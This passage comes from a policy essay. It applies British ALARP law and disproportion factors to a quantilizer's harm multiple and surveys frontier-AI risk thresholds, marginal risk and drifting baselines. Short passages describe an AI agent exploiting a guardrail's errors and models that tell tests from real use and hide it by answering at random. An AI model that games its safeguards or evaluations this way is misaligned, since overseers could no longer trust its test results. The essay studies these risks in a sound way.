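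Bengio takes a similar approach to harm in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. A guardrail would search for plausible hypotheses under which a proposed action is dangerous, calculate an upper bound on the probability of harm, and block the action if the bound was too high. The guardrail would have to avoid grossly overestimating that probability, the AI agent might learn to exploit its errors, and someone would have to decide what bound is too high.

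### Whether extinction allows any multiple above 1

One response to this uncertainty is to forbid any increase in the risk of extinction, which means a limit of M = 1. British law already bans a few activities because no precaution seems certain to work. For example, it prohibits 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure is hard to control. The case for a ban is stronger when the harm could be extinction and nobody can test the precautions.

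Kent finds the usual reply, that humans already run such risks, unconvincing. The asteroid test is one form of this reply. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. People can also take measures against asteroids, so even the natural risk does not set a fixed level of tolerable risk.

The reply is stronger for an AI system that replaces human decision-makers than for a new collider, because the AI system removes the risk from the humans it replaces. This supports M = 1, but M = 2 could double the risk and needs a separate justification.

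The best justification would be that the system reduces some other risk of extinction. Suppose humans in some position had a 10⁻¹² chance a year of causing extinction, so that M = 50 could add 4.9 × 10⁻¹¹. If the system's better decisions cut the asteroid risk of 10⁻⁹ by a tenth, they would remove 10⁻¹⁰, about twice as much. Insisting on M = 1 would then make extinction more likely. Kent accepts that research might bring such benefits, but adds that it might also bring unforeseen harms. Nothing guarantees the benefit, whereas the theorem limits the added harm if engineers build the system correctly.

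Regulators can avoid much of the problem by controlling which positions AI systems take over. If no operating policy at a single chemical plant could cause extinction, an ideal quantilizer there can't cause it either, and regulators can set M based on the plant's ordinary accidents. In a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses, a human could conceivably cause a global catastrophe, with a probability that nobody can estimate. Without knowing that probability, a regulator could defend only M = 1 there. Even at M = 1, the system would have to imitate people accurately in situations that have never occurred. Until engineers can test whether it does, the case for leaving such positions to humans is strong.

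## Reducing the multiple as far as is reasonably practicable

For the chemical plant's ordinary accidents, the British limit on individual risk allows a harm multiple (M) of up to 50, and the frequency–consequence line lowers that to 5. A company that meets both limits may still have to reduce M further. According to *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from the offshore industry's trade body, Oil & Gas UK, British law requires a company to keep the risk to each person below the upper limit and then to make the overall risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The guidance adds that single decisions rarely change the total risk enough for the limit to matter, so they usually depend on the ALARP requirement.

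### A collapse in a coal mine

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a court case about a mining accident. The side of an underground road collapsed on a miner, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines. According to CASCAIDr's 2017 summary of the case, the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless they could prove that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

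In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith wrote that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The law excuses the owner only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board had not made this comparison. It had to shore up only the roads in its mines that needed it.

This test favours safety because the owner has to prove that a precaution is not worth taking. Any doubt therefore counts against the owner, and a precaution may be compulsory even if it costs more than it saves. The court also said that cost should get less weight as the risk increases. UKOPA's guide for pipeline operators, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), quotes this passage, which is the origin of the regulators' practice of demanding more for larger risks.

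### From good practice to the disproportion factor

An ALARP decision starts with good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. A company has to follow them or show that its own measures work at least as well, and in most cases that is enough. No such standard exists for a quantilizer's M. For new technology, HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* advises following whatever good practice applies, then considering whether further measures would reduce the risk. The plant would therefore need the same gas detectors and relief valves as any other, whatever the value of M.

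The company then lists further precautions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical hazards and has since been withdrawn, reduced this to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" Oil & Gas UK prefers measures that remove or shrink a hazard to those that make accidents less likely, and ranks evacuation last. Storing less of the dangerous chemical shrinks the hazard, so it ranks above lowering M, which makes accidents less likely.

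Next, an analyst compares the cost of each precaution with the value of preventing the deaths it would avert. The value of preventing a death is a standard sum for small reductions in many people's risk, and does not put a price on any particular person. HSE documents have used values of about £1 million and, for 2008, £1.65 million.

Suppose a barrier at the plant costs £5,000 a year and halves the frequency of the accident that kills 1,000 people. Under human control, it would prevent 0.001 deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth £2 million (an invented figure), the benefit is £2,000 a year and the cost is 2.5 times as large. With M = 5, the barrier could prevent up to 0.005 deaths a year, worth £10,000, which is twice its cost. A company that raises M may therefore have to take other precautions that it could previously refuse.

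The last step is to decide how large this ratio must be before the company may refuse. No court has given authoritative guidance on this threshold, called the disproportion factor, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE inspectors use rules of thumb, some of which go back to HSE's evidence at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, also from HSE, gives similar figures for major hazards such as chemical works, and the UK government's nuclear review describes how the nuclear industry interprets the test.

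| Where the factor applies | Level of risk | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B evidence | Workers | Up to 3 |
| | Public, low risk | 2 |
| | Public, high risk | 10 |
| Major hazards | Close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly 2 |
| | At the upper limit | At least 10 |
| Nuclear practice | At the regulator's safety objective | 1 |
| | At the regulator's basic safety level | 10 |

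Between the two ends, HSE relies on professional judgement. The withdrawn guidance admitted that it was unclear how the factor should rise with risk.

An ordinary cost–benefit analysis would use a factor of 1. Jones-Lee and Aven, in *ALARP—What does it really mean?*, set out to resolve the apparent conflict between this and the use of a higher factor. One reason for a higher factor is that HSE thinks estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Another is that the people in danger are often not the people who save money by leaving out a precaution. Neither reason leads to a particular number. A high factor can also lead to more deaths if the money would otherwise pay for safety elsewhere. A hospital service that spent £20 million to prevent one death might have prevented ten with the same money. This objection is weaker for a company whose only alternative is to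 keep the money as profit.

### Lowering M one step at a time

The same test gives a rule for M: keep lowering it until the benefit lost in the next cut would be grossly disproportionate to the harm avoided. Let B(M) be the yearly benefit of the system compared with the human controllers, c the expected deaths a year under those controllers, and v the value of preventing a death. For a cut from M₁ to M₂, the ratio of benefit lost to harm avoided is:

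(B(M₁) − B(M₂)) / (v × c × (M₁ − M₂))

The company has to make the cut unless this ratio exceeds the disproportion factor.

At the plant, c is 0.0042 and v is £2 million, so expected harm costs at most £8,400 × M a year. To estimate the benefit, suppose the profits from human policies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £100,000 a year (also invented). A quantilizer's average gain is then M × φ(z) standard deviations, where z is the cut-off score and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. For M = 10, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so the gain is 1.755 standard deviations, or about £175,500 a year. It is about £140,000 for M = 5 and £79,800 for M = 2.

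| Cut in M | Benefit lost a year | Harm avoided a year, at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | £35,500 | £42,000 | 0.85 |
| 5 to 2 | £60,200 | £25,200 | 2.4 |
| 2 to 1 | £79,800 | £8,400 | 9.5 |

With a factor of 1, the company must cut M to 5 but no further. A factor of 3 requires M = 2, and a factor of 10 allows only imitation. Higher multiples are harder to justify because the ceiling on harm rises in proportion to M, while the benefit rises more and more slowly. With M = 100, the system would earn £267,000 a year more than the humans, but the ceiling on harm would be £840,000.

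If the factor rises with risk, the plant ends up at M = 2. With M = 5, accidents that kill 1,000 people could be as frequent as the British line allows, and HSE expects a factor of at least 10 at that limit, so the company has to make the next cut. With M = 2, these accidents are at most 40 per cent as frequent as the line allows. The withdrawn guidance put the edge of the broadly acceptable region for such accidents at a hundredth of the limit. If the factor rises from 1 at that edge to 10 at the limit, it is between about 4 and 8 when M is 2, depending on how it rises. The final cut has a ratio of 9.5, which is above this range, so the company may refuse it.

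The answers also depend on the size of the steps. If the system discards only the worst-scoring quarter of human policies, M is 1.33. This gains £42,400 a year and adds at most £2,800 of expected harm, a ratio of 15, so it would be acceptable even with a factor of 10. If the company can set M to any value and lowers it in very small steps, factors of 1, 3 and 10 lead to multiples of about 6.3, 2.7 and 1.3. The frequency–consequence line would still limit the multiple of 6.3 to 5.

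Oil & Gas UK describes a similar problem with ordinary precautions. An expensive precaution may be reasonably practicable by itself, but not after the company has taken a cheaper one that removes part of the risk. HSE deals with this by comparing every option with the same baseline and not accepting a much cheaper option that protects people less. This works well for a short list of precautions but badly for M, because the result would depend on the company's opening proposal. Cutting M from 50 to 1 in one step would lose £242,000 and avoid up to £412,000 of harm, so even a factor of 1 would require imitation. A company that opened with M = 5 could keep that value under the same factor. Reducing M in small steps avoids this dependence on the opening proposal.

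### When the estimates are wrong

These calculations use a ceiling on harm, and the real harm may be much lower. If it were half the ceiling at every M, all the ratios would double and a factor of 3 would allow M = 5 instead of 2. A ceiling is not the "cautious best estimate" of risk that HSE asks for, but HSE also expects precautions that look reasonable at first sight when the uncertainty is large or the worst accident is severe. A regulator could fairly use the ceiling until the company has good evidence of how danger varies with the score.

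The human baseline affects the result even more. If the human controllers cause ten times as many deaths as estimated, the three ratios fall to 0.085, 0.24 and 0.95, and the company has to imitate people even with a factor of 1. If they cause a tenth as many, the ratios rise to 8.5, 24 and 95, and a factor of 3 allows M = 10. HSE tells companies to test how such changes affect their results. A company that can't narrow this range has not proved that the cuts are grossly disproportionate, and under *Edwards* it has to make them.

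The calculation is close to useless for a position in which humans could cause extinction. At £2 million each, 8 billion deaths would cost £16 quadrillion. If humans had a 10⁻¹² chance a year of causing them, each unit of M would add at most £16,000 of expected harm a year. With the same benefits as at the plant, and counting only this harm, the cut from M = 2 to M = 1 would have a ratio of 5. The ratio would be 50 at a probability of 10⁻¹³ and 0.5 at 10⁻¹¹, and nobody can tell these probabilities apart. HSE takes a precautionary approach when there is good reason to think serious harm might occur and the science is too uncertain for cost–benefit analysis to rule out a precaution. Here that would mean M = 1.

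### Whether lost profit is a sacrifice

All of these ratios count lost profit as a cost of lowering M, but the law may not allow this. HSE defines costs as the additional human, physical and financial resources that a company uses to carry out a precaution. Lowering M uses almost none, because an engineer only has to change a number. If only these resources count as costs, the company always has to keep lowering M until it returns to imitation.

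A broader reading is more convincing. Asquith's "money, time or trouble" can include money that a company fails to earn, and since HSE already subtracts a company's savings from the cost of a precaution, it would be inconsistent to ignore lost earnings. The nuclear review says that ALARP does not explicitly include wider benefits to society, although regulators have sometimes used "trouble" to judge whether a nuclear plant should keep running. The review recommended legislation that would settle much of this by requiring decision-makers to consider whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity, including "to a particular extent, or in a particular way". A low M restricts how the system runs the plant, so this wording would probably cover the lost performance.

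However, if lost profit counts, a company with more to gain may expose its neighbours to more danger. If one standard deviation were worth £1 million instead of £100,000, a factor of 3 would allow M = 10, even if the neighbours got nothing. The frequency–consequence line would still limit M to 5. Below that limit, ALARP does nothing to make the risk fair to people who bear it without sharing the benefit.

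A regulator could respond by counting only the benefits that reach the people at risk. If the neighbours received a tenth of the extra profit, all three ratios would be below 1 and M would have to be 1. Counting benefits this way would depart from *Edwards*, in which the sacrifice is the owner's, and would give the company a reason to share more of the profit.

The benefits may also be speculative, because a quantilizer's expected score can differ from the profit it actually makes, particularly at high multiples, where the best scores are more likely to be overestimates. If only half the expected gain were real, the ratios would be 0.42, 1.2 and 4.8, and factors of 1, 3 and 10 would still lead to multiples of 5, 2 and 1, but larger errors would change the result.

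Profits appear in the accounts within a few years, so the company could start with a low M and use its results to improve the estimate. Benefits that might arrive decades later, such as discoveries the system could help make, are much harder to check. Since the company has to prove gross disproportion, a regulator should give such benefits little weight until there is evidence for them. HSE also does not accept a cost–benefit analysis as the only argument for refusing a precaution.

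### Using ALARP to remove a safeguard

An existing plant already operates at M = 1. The company might install a quantilizer with M = 2, then argue that returning to the human level would cost 9.5 times as much as the harm it would avoid. Safety engineers call this argument reverse ALARP. In Oil & Gas UK's example, a safeguard on an ageing installation stops working, and the operator claims that repairing it would cost far too much for the few years the installation has left. The guidance rejects this argument. The operator once installed the safeguard, so good practice must include repairing it, unless the original reason for it no longer applies.

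HSE likewise says that relaxing a safeguard should be exceptional. It might be justified if new evidence showed that a chemical was much less toxic than people thought, or if far fewer people were at risk. Companies may drop voluntary standards that go beyond good practice, but the human level of safety at the plant is not obviously such a standard.

Read strictly, this would forbid any M above 1 at an existing plant but could allow M = 2 at an identical new one. That difference is hard to defend to the neighbours, who would face the same danger in either case. But the strict reading would stop a company from raising M whenever its profits grew. The best compromise is probably to require evidence of lower harm before any increase in M, and not to accept higher profits as a reason.

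The company could also replace the safeguard it gives up. Suppose a physical barrier would halve the frequency of every accident, whatever policy was in use, and cost £50,000 a year. Under human control it would save 0.0021 deaths a year, worth £4,200. Its cost would be about 12 times the benefit, so the company could refuse it even with a disproportion factor of 10. But the company could pay for the barrier out of the £79,800 a year it gains from a quantilizer with M = 2. No accident could then be more frequent than it is now, and the company would still be about £30,000 a year better off. This fits HSE's rule that a company may depart from good practice if its alternative is at least as effective. It is also a better use of ALARP than arguing about how much extra danger a given profit justifies.

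### Whether regulators should demand more than the limit

The nuclear review criticises ALARP for continually tightening safety requirements with no effective stopping point. For example, a reactor developer added expensive filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the filters reduced each exposed person's annual risk of a fatal cancer by 1 in 200 million, on the usual assumption that risk is proportional to dose. At £2 million per death prevented, that reduction is worth one penny per person per year.

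The filters would almost certainly have failed the test in *Edwards*, so this is an argument against misusing ALARP more than against the principle. The review found that nuclear operators mostly defend their decisions in words, rarely calculate costs and benefits, and add precautions because that is easier than arguing with the regulator. It recommended more cost–benefit analysis, which would help here.

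The review's other remedy goes further, replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. The review points out that Lord Mance, in the Supreme Court, called "gross disproportion" "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, although lawyers disagree about whether his comment is binding. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects the recommendation to have important effects well beyond the nuclear industry. At the chemical plant, reducing the factor from 3 to 1 would raise M from 2 to 5.

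The UK government's response to the review, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), was more cautious. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation by the end of 2026 while maintaining the protection of workers and the public. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the review's 47 recommendations. Some clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), argue that the reform rests on assumption instead of evidence and downplays the safety risks.

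The United States has moved to drop a similar principle. For 50 years, American users of radioactive materials, including hospitals and power stations, have had to keep doses below fixed limits and "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to adopt "science-based radiation limits". *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA and that the NRC proposed to follow in July 2026. The dose limits would stay the same, but a "graded approach" would replace ALARA, with stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the limits. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the NRC was still preparing to abandon the rule in late August.

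The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change removes ambiguity without lowering safety standards. Nieh expected little change at existing large reactors but thought companies designing smaller ones could move faster if they knew exactly what the rules required. Supporters of the change also doubt the assumption behind ALARA that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. If doses below some threshold were safe, reducing them further would not lower that risk.

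*How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that it is very hard to tell whether low doses cause cancer, and warns that people near nuclear sites could receive higher doses under the new rule. The NRC replies that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. Britain, which is keeping the model, estimates that each millisievert adds about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying of cancer. If that estimate is right, letting doses rise towards the limits would cause some deaths, and uncertainty about the model doesn't show that there would be none.

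The complaint about ambiguity also applies to the chemical plant, because a company designing an AI system needs to know what multiple it may use. A regulator could remove much of the ambiguity by publishing the disproportion factor, the value of preventing a death and the method for estimating benefits. Dropping the duty would also make the permitted multiple clear, but it would be worse for the neighbours because the company could raise M from 2 to the limit of 5. That would earn the company about £60,000 more a year and allow up to 0.0126 more expected deaths a year, or about one every 80 years.

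## Risk criteria in the governance of advanced AI

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have mostly written their own rules on how much risk to accept. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions. They could base these thresholds on estimated risk, model capabilities, or other factors, and leading developers have mostly chosen capabilities.

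*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might forbid a model from raising the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold describes an ability that triggers extra precautions, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The British limits on individual risk and large accidents are risk thresholds. The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold for computing power, 10²⁵ operations in training, to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but computing power is an even rougher guide to danger than capability.

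### From a tolerable risk to a capability test

Evaluators can test a capability more easily than they can estimate a risk, but the danger a capability poses also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself. A company that sets a separate capability threshold for each danger may therefore accept much more risk from one than from another without noticing. Risk thresholds can use the same units for every danger, and setting them in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

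There is little data on past AI accidents, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate of its risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then model how a capability could lead to harm. This would show roughly how capable a model could become before the risk exceeded the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want the results to inform decisions but not determine them.

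Suppose a regulator allowed one model to add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people, the same frequency that the British line allows for an industrial site. If someone attempts such an attack once every 20 years, the model could raise the attacker's chance of success by at most:

(1/100,000) ÷ (1/20) = 1/5,000, or 0.02 percentage points

If safeguards blocked 99 per cent of the model's help, the company could set its capability threshold at the point where the model would raise that chance by 2 percentage points without safeguards. All these inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real rate of attempts. If people made one attempt every 200 years, both allowances would be ten times as large.

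Whoever sets the limit must also specify which dangers it covers. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Without a combined limit, an AI company could divide one danger into several and claim a full allowance for each, much as a reactor designer could once have done by splitting up an accident sequence.

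Most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from another industry, but those limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues report that, for accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British criterion for transporting dangerous substances makes a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable. A Swiss criterion for fixed installations and tunnels sets the limit at 1 in a billion a year. At the chemical plant, the British criterion would allow a harm multiple (M) of 50 and the Swiss one only 0.0005.

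### Numbers for particular dangers

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) would treat a model as intolerable if it raised an attacker's chance of success with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon by at least 25 percentage points. Where a study compares novices with experts, the threshold is halfway between the two, provided that this is a rise of at least 10 points. Researchers measure these effects in uplift studies, in which one group plans a fictitious attack using only the internet and another uses the internet and the model. Experts then rate the plans.

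The threshold is a difference in success rates, so the multiple it allows depends on the baseline. If attackers already succeed half the time, a rise of 25 percentage points multiplies their success rate by 1.5. If they succeed once in 1,000 attempts, the same rise multiplies it by about 250. If attackers make one attempt every 20 years, the rise would add about one successful attack every 80 years, which is 1,250 times the limit in the earlier example.

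Raman and colleagues describe their thresholds as conservative, since they leave a margin before a model gives a novice the abilities of an expert. But they do not derive the 25 points from a tolerable number of deaths. The figure is practical to test, since by the usual statistical standards a study with a few dozen people in each group could detect a rise from 0.1 to 25.1 per cent. Detecting a rise of 0.02 points from the same baseline would take more than 400,000 people in each group. No experiment could directly check a limit as strict as those for industrial sites, so such a limit would have to rely on models of how attacks happen.

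Raman and colleagues' other main threshold concerns models that could deceive their evaluators. A model that cannot tell a test from real use should guess correctly about half the time. They would treat a success rate of 60 per cent as intolerable unless there was strong evidence that the model's aims matched those of its developers. They are less confident in this threshold, because a model that recognised the test could answer at random to hide the fact. The success rate does not directly measure the probability of harm, but it affects how far a measured multiple can be trusted, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of a low multiple if the model behaves differently elsewhere.

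The sample thresholds for misinformation and loss of control leave the percentages blank. Whoever fills them in must make the same judgement about tolerable harm as the quantilizer's designer.

### Estimating the probability of AI disasters

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a rare accident by breaking it into steps, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply it to general-purpose models. Assessors examine what a model can do, what it knows, what it can connect to and which parts of society it could affect. They then construct chains of events that end in harm and estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it. A simple chain might be:

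P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Multiplying probabilities of 10, 10 and 1 per cent gives 1 in 10,000. If each true probability were three times the estimate, the result would be 27 times as high. Assessors use broad bands to avoid false precision. The method has six levels of severity, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and nine levels of likelihood, from odds better than 1 in 10 to odds below 1 in a trillion. A table converts each combination into a risk level between 0 and 9.

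The bands make very different dangers comparable, but they are too coarse to enforce most of the multiples calculated for the plant. If a band covers a factor of ten, accidents could become five times as frequent without changing their rating. The final report card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios. This prevents harmless scenarios from diluting a severe one, but ten scenarios at the same level get the same rating as one. Frequency–consequence lines have a similar fault, since only the worst point on the curve counts.

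Wisakanto and colleagues let users of the results choose the tolerable level of risk. Their tool was still a spreadsheet in early testing in 2025, but it gives absolute estimates with written reasons, which a regulator would need before applying any of the industrial limits to AI.

### Who decides what is tolerable

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four industries, public authorities define acceptable risk, companies must show that they meet the standard, and inspections continue after a product or plant is in use. AI developers, by contrast, were choosing both the risk limit and the way to measure it, which Behrens and Özcan call an inversion of normal practice.

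Companies could respond differently to finding the same dangerous capability in a model. Behrens and Özcan compared the policies in force in October 2024 for a model that could help a science student create a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic's policy committed it to stop developing such a model, while OpenAI's only ruled out deploying it. An undeployed model can still do harm if someone steals it.

The four industries are not equally good precedents, though. Drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its side effects, but the patient usually gets both and can refuse the treatment. Someone who dies in a cyberattack on a hospital may never have used the AI system that helped the attacker. Nuclear power is a closer comparison because it also endangers bystanders.

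The frameworks that companies have published since the Seoul summit still contain little about tolerable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from established risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

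A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would improve its score, but only to 54 per cent overall and 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk, the part that includes risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. But neighbours of a chemical plant would not accept a promise to avoid "severe" risk in place of a limit, and a regulator could not enforce such a promise.

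New laws require companies to explain their risk limits but do not set those limits. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories must set criteria for accepting each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. They normally do this by defining measurable tiers of capability, and may add estimates of risk. They must also allow a safety margin, justify their criteria, and hold back a model if its risks are unacceptable. The Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, subject to oversight by the EU's AI Office.

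California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. HSE's criterion for large accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, and SB 53 sets none. Because companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, the law may also give them a reason to promise less.

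*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still lists unresolved problems in setting risk criteria and deciding which risks to accept. It attributes such problems to a lack of scientific consensus, conflicts with established risk management, or poor implementation of methods that experts already agree on. The lack of a limit on harm seems to stem partly from each of these. The EU Code, SB 53 and the proposals above set no numerical limit on expected harm and do not specify how many times as much harm as a human an AI system may cause. Standards for automated driving come closest, because they compare vehicles with human drivers.

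### Marginal risk and a baseline that moves

In frontier AI governance, the closest concept to a harm multiple is marginal risk, which here means the risk that a new model adds. Evaluators compare attacks with and without a chatbot's help because a chatbot that helps an attacker, unlike a quantilizer that takes over from human controllers, does not replace anyone.

Koessler and colleagues advise stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Like a percentage, M has the weakness that its effect in absolute terms depends on the human baseline.

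The harder problem is choosing what to compare the model with. Suppose attackers succeed in 2 per cent of attempts without AI, 10 per cent with a model that anyone can already download, and 11 per cent with a new model. The new model multiplies their success rate by 1.1 compared with the existing model, but by 5.5 compared with no AI.

There is a good case for using the smaller figure when deciding whether to release the new model. Withholding it would prevent only one successful attack per 100 attempts, because attackers could use the existing model instead. If the new model had large benefits, blocking it because of the full rise from 2 to 11 per cent would give up those benefits for little extra safety.

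However, this reasoning can justify a long series of increases. Suppose each release carries 20 per cent more risk than the one before, and a regulator considers an increase of that size tolerable. The table also shows the effect of a fixed ceiling of twice the original risk.

| Release | Risk compared with the previous release | Risk compared with the original level | Within a ceiling of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
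| 1 | 1.2 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.73 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.07 | No |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.49 | No |

Every release passes the marginal test, but after five releases the risk is about 2.5 times its starting level. If a series of AI systems at the chemical plant followed the same pattern, the ninth would exceed an M of 5. Limiting the absolute increase would only slow the growth, as with repeated upgrades under the rail criterion of minimum endogenous mortality. Evaluators might also miss the growth, since a 20 per cent rise could easily be smaller than the error in their estimates.

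Standards could weaken across the industry even if every company estimated its marginal risk correctly. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could have that effect. Koessler and colleagues describe a worse version, in which companies also compare themselves with models they expect competitors to release. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expected the others to do so.

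Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially. They are most concerned about models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. A company cannot recall copies that other people already have, so once such a model has raised the baseline, the baseline stays high unless society's defences improve. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, however, and the baseline may then fall. In the earlier example, a new model that seemed to add only one percentage point would be responsible for nine if the older one were withdrawn.

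### A ceiling that does not move

Fixing the date of the comparison would stop the baseline from drifting. According to Raman and colleagues, Anthropic's October 2024 policy did something similar for weapons by referring to the information available on the web in about 2023. A fixed baseline shows how far risk has risen, but a regulator would also need a ceiling on total risk to limit further increases.

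If R₀ is the risk before the first release and R is the risk after a new one, the ceiling requires R ≤ C × R₀, where C is the largest total increase the regulator will tolerate. C works like M, except that it covers every model on the market together. A marginal test could continue alongside the ceiling. The ceiling would have stopped the fourth release in the table, however small its own contribution looked.

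The main objection to a ceiling is that it can block a nearly harmless model because of what others have already released. If downloadable models had already pushed the risk above the ceiling, refusing another model that added no risk would not reduce it. The regulator could then allow that model but require any model that added risk to come with safeguards or public defences that removed at least as much. Otherwise, early developers would get most of the allowance, just as the first of ten chemical plants near the same resident could leave almost none for the others.

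A ceiling set as a multiple of the human baseline also fails for harms that people have never caused. If the human baseline for an AI system escaping human control is zero, any multiple of it is also zero. Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting the total level of risk for new dangers like this. Such a limit has to be an absolute probability, and the thresholds people have proposed for extinction differ enormously.

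A company cannot enforce a ceiling on total risk because it controls only its own models. It also has a commercial interest in a high limit, while much of the harm would fall on other people. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy to set risk thresholds. Regulators would also have to divide the total allowed risk between companies and agree on that total with other countries, because people can use the same model almost anywhere.
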